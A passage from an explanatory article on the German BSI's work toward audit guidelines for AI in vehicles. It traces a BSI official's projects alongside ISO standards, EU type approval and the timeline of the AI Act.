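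The BSI has since published separate test catalogues for finance and public administration, according to the consultancy usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*. In July 2026 it released a draft audit framework called A5, open for comment until the end of August. The first part is a baseline module for any AI technology and any application, according to usd's *A5* (2026). This fits von Twickel's idea well, but no source connects him with either project.

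Von Twickel's slides leave ethics and user acceptance out of the BSI's concern without giving a reason, but the 2022 white paper gives one. It covers only technical aspects that can be assessed objectively, and leaves bias, data privacy and human oversight to others, though it calls them very important.

That is a sensible division of labour for a cybersecurity authority, but it fits poorly with the call to judge the whole system in use. The safety of a traffic-sign assistant depends partly on whether drivers trust the display too much, so an audit of the whole system has to include the driver.

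### The planned guideline and the newer standards

A follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, was already running when von Twickel spoke. The same partners planned to try the requirements on more complex systems, including industrial ones, and to test how well current defences work. They also planned a technical guideline for homologation, the official approval of a vehicle type. According to B2B Cyber Security, the project was due to end in September 2024.

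The BSI does not appear to have published a final report or the guideline. On its page about automated driving, which seems to date from early 2023, the BSI calls the results of the first project "a first step" towards a guideline. The programme of a car electronics conference, *ELIV 2024* (2024), includes a paper on auditing guidelines for AI-based driving components with a focus on security. The subject closely matches the project, but a connection is unconfirmed.

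International standards have moved faster. Von Twickel listed three drafts that matter for vehicles, and all three have since come out:

- ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety and AI in general, in 2024
- ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles, also in 2024
- ISO/TS 5083, on the design and testing of automated driving systems, in 2025

None of them is a full international standard. The first is a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements, and the others are preliminary documents that ISO publishes while a field is still developing. Two specialists at CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, found ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 incomplete for testing machine learning and have proposed extra phases for data preparation, training and deployment.

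### Vehicle approval and the AI Act

Carmakers in the EU need type approval before they can sell a vehicle, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains, and some of the duties also apply indirectly to their suppliers. A BSI guideline could therefore influence approvals mainly by being incorporated into European or UN rules. The UN working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) has discussed the effect of AI on these rules since 2020, according to Fernández Llorca (2024).

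The EU's AI Act affects vehicles mostly indirectly. It amends the two main EU regulations on vehicle approval so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for AI in safety components. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI do not apply directly to vehicles. The VDA, the German car industry's association, supports the Commission's view that AI in a regulated product is not automatically high-risk.

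An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The delay probably changes little for carmakers, who depend on the approval rules anyway.

The BSI expects a larger role in applying the Act. In its *Stellungnahme des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik zur öffentlichen Anhörung* (2026), a statement to the German parliament on a draft law, the agency welcomed several new tasks. It would work with the Federal Network Agency to write binding specifications for cybersecurity tests, and it would contribute to European standards. It would also authorise the bodies that assess high-risk AI, but only in biometrics, von Twickel's former field, and not in transport.

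His personal role in standardisation is unclear. His 2023 slides list the BSI's participation in working groups at ENISA, the European standards body ETSI and ISO, and in a GRVA workshop on AI, but do not name the attendees. His documented contributions are the papers, the white paper and the project management. The only sign of a public talk from 2024 to 2026 is his speaker profile at the Intercharge Network Conference, which gives neither a title nor a date.
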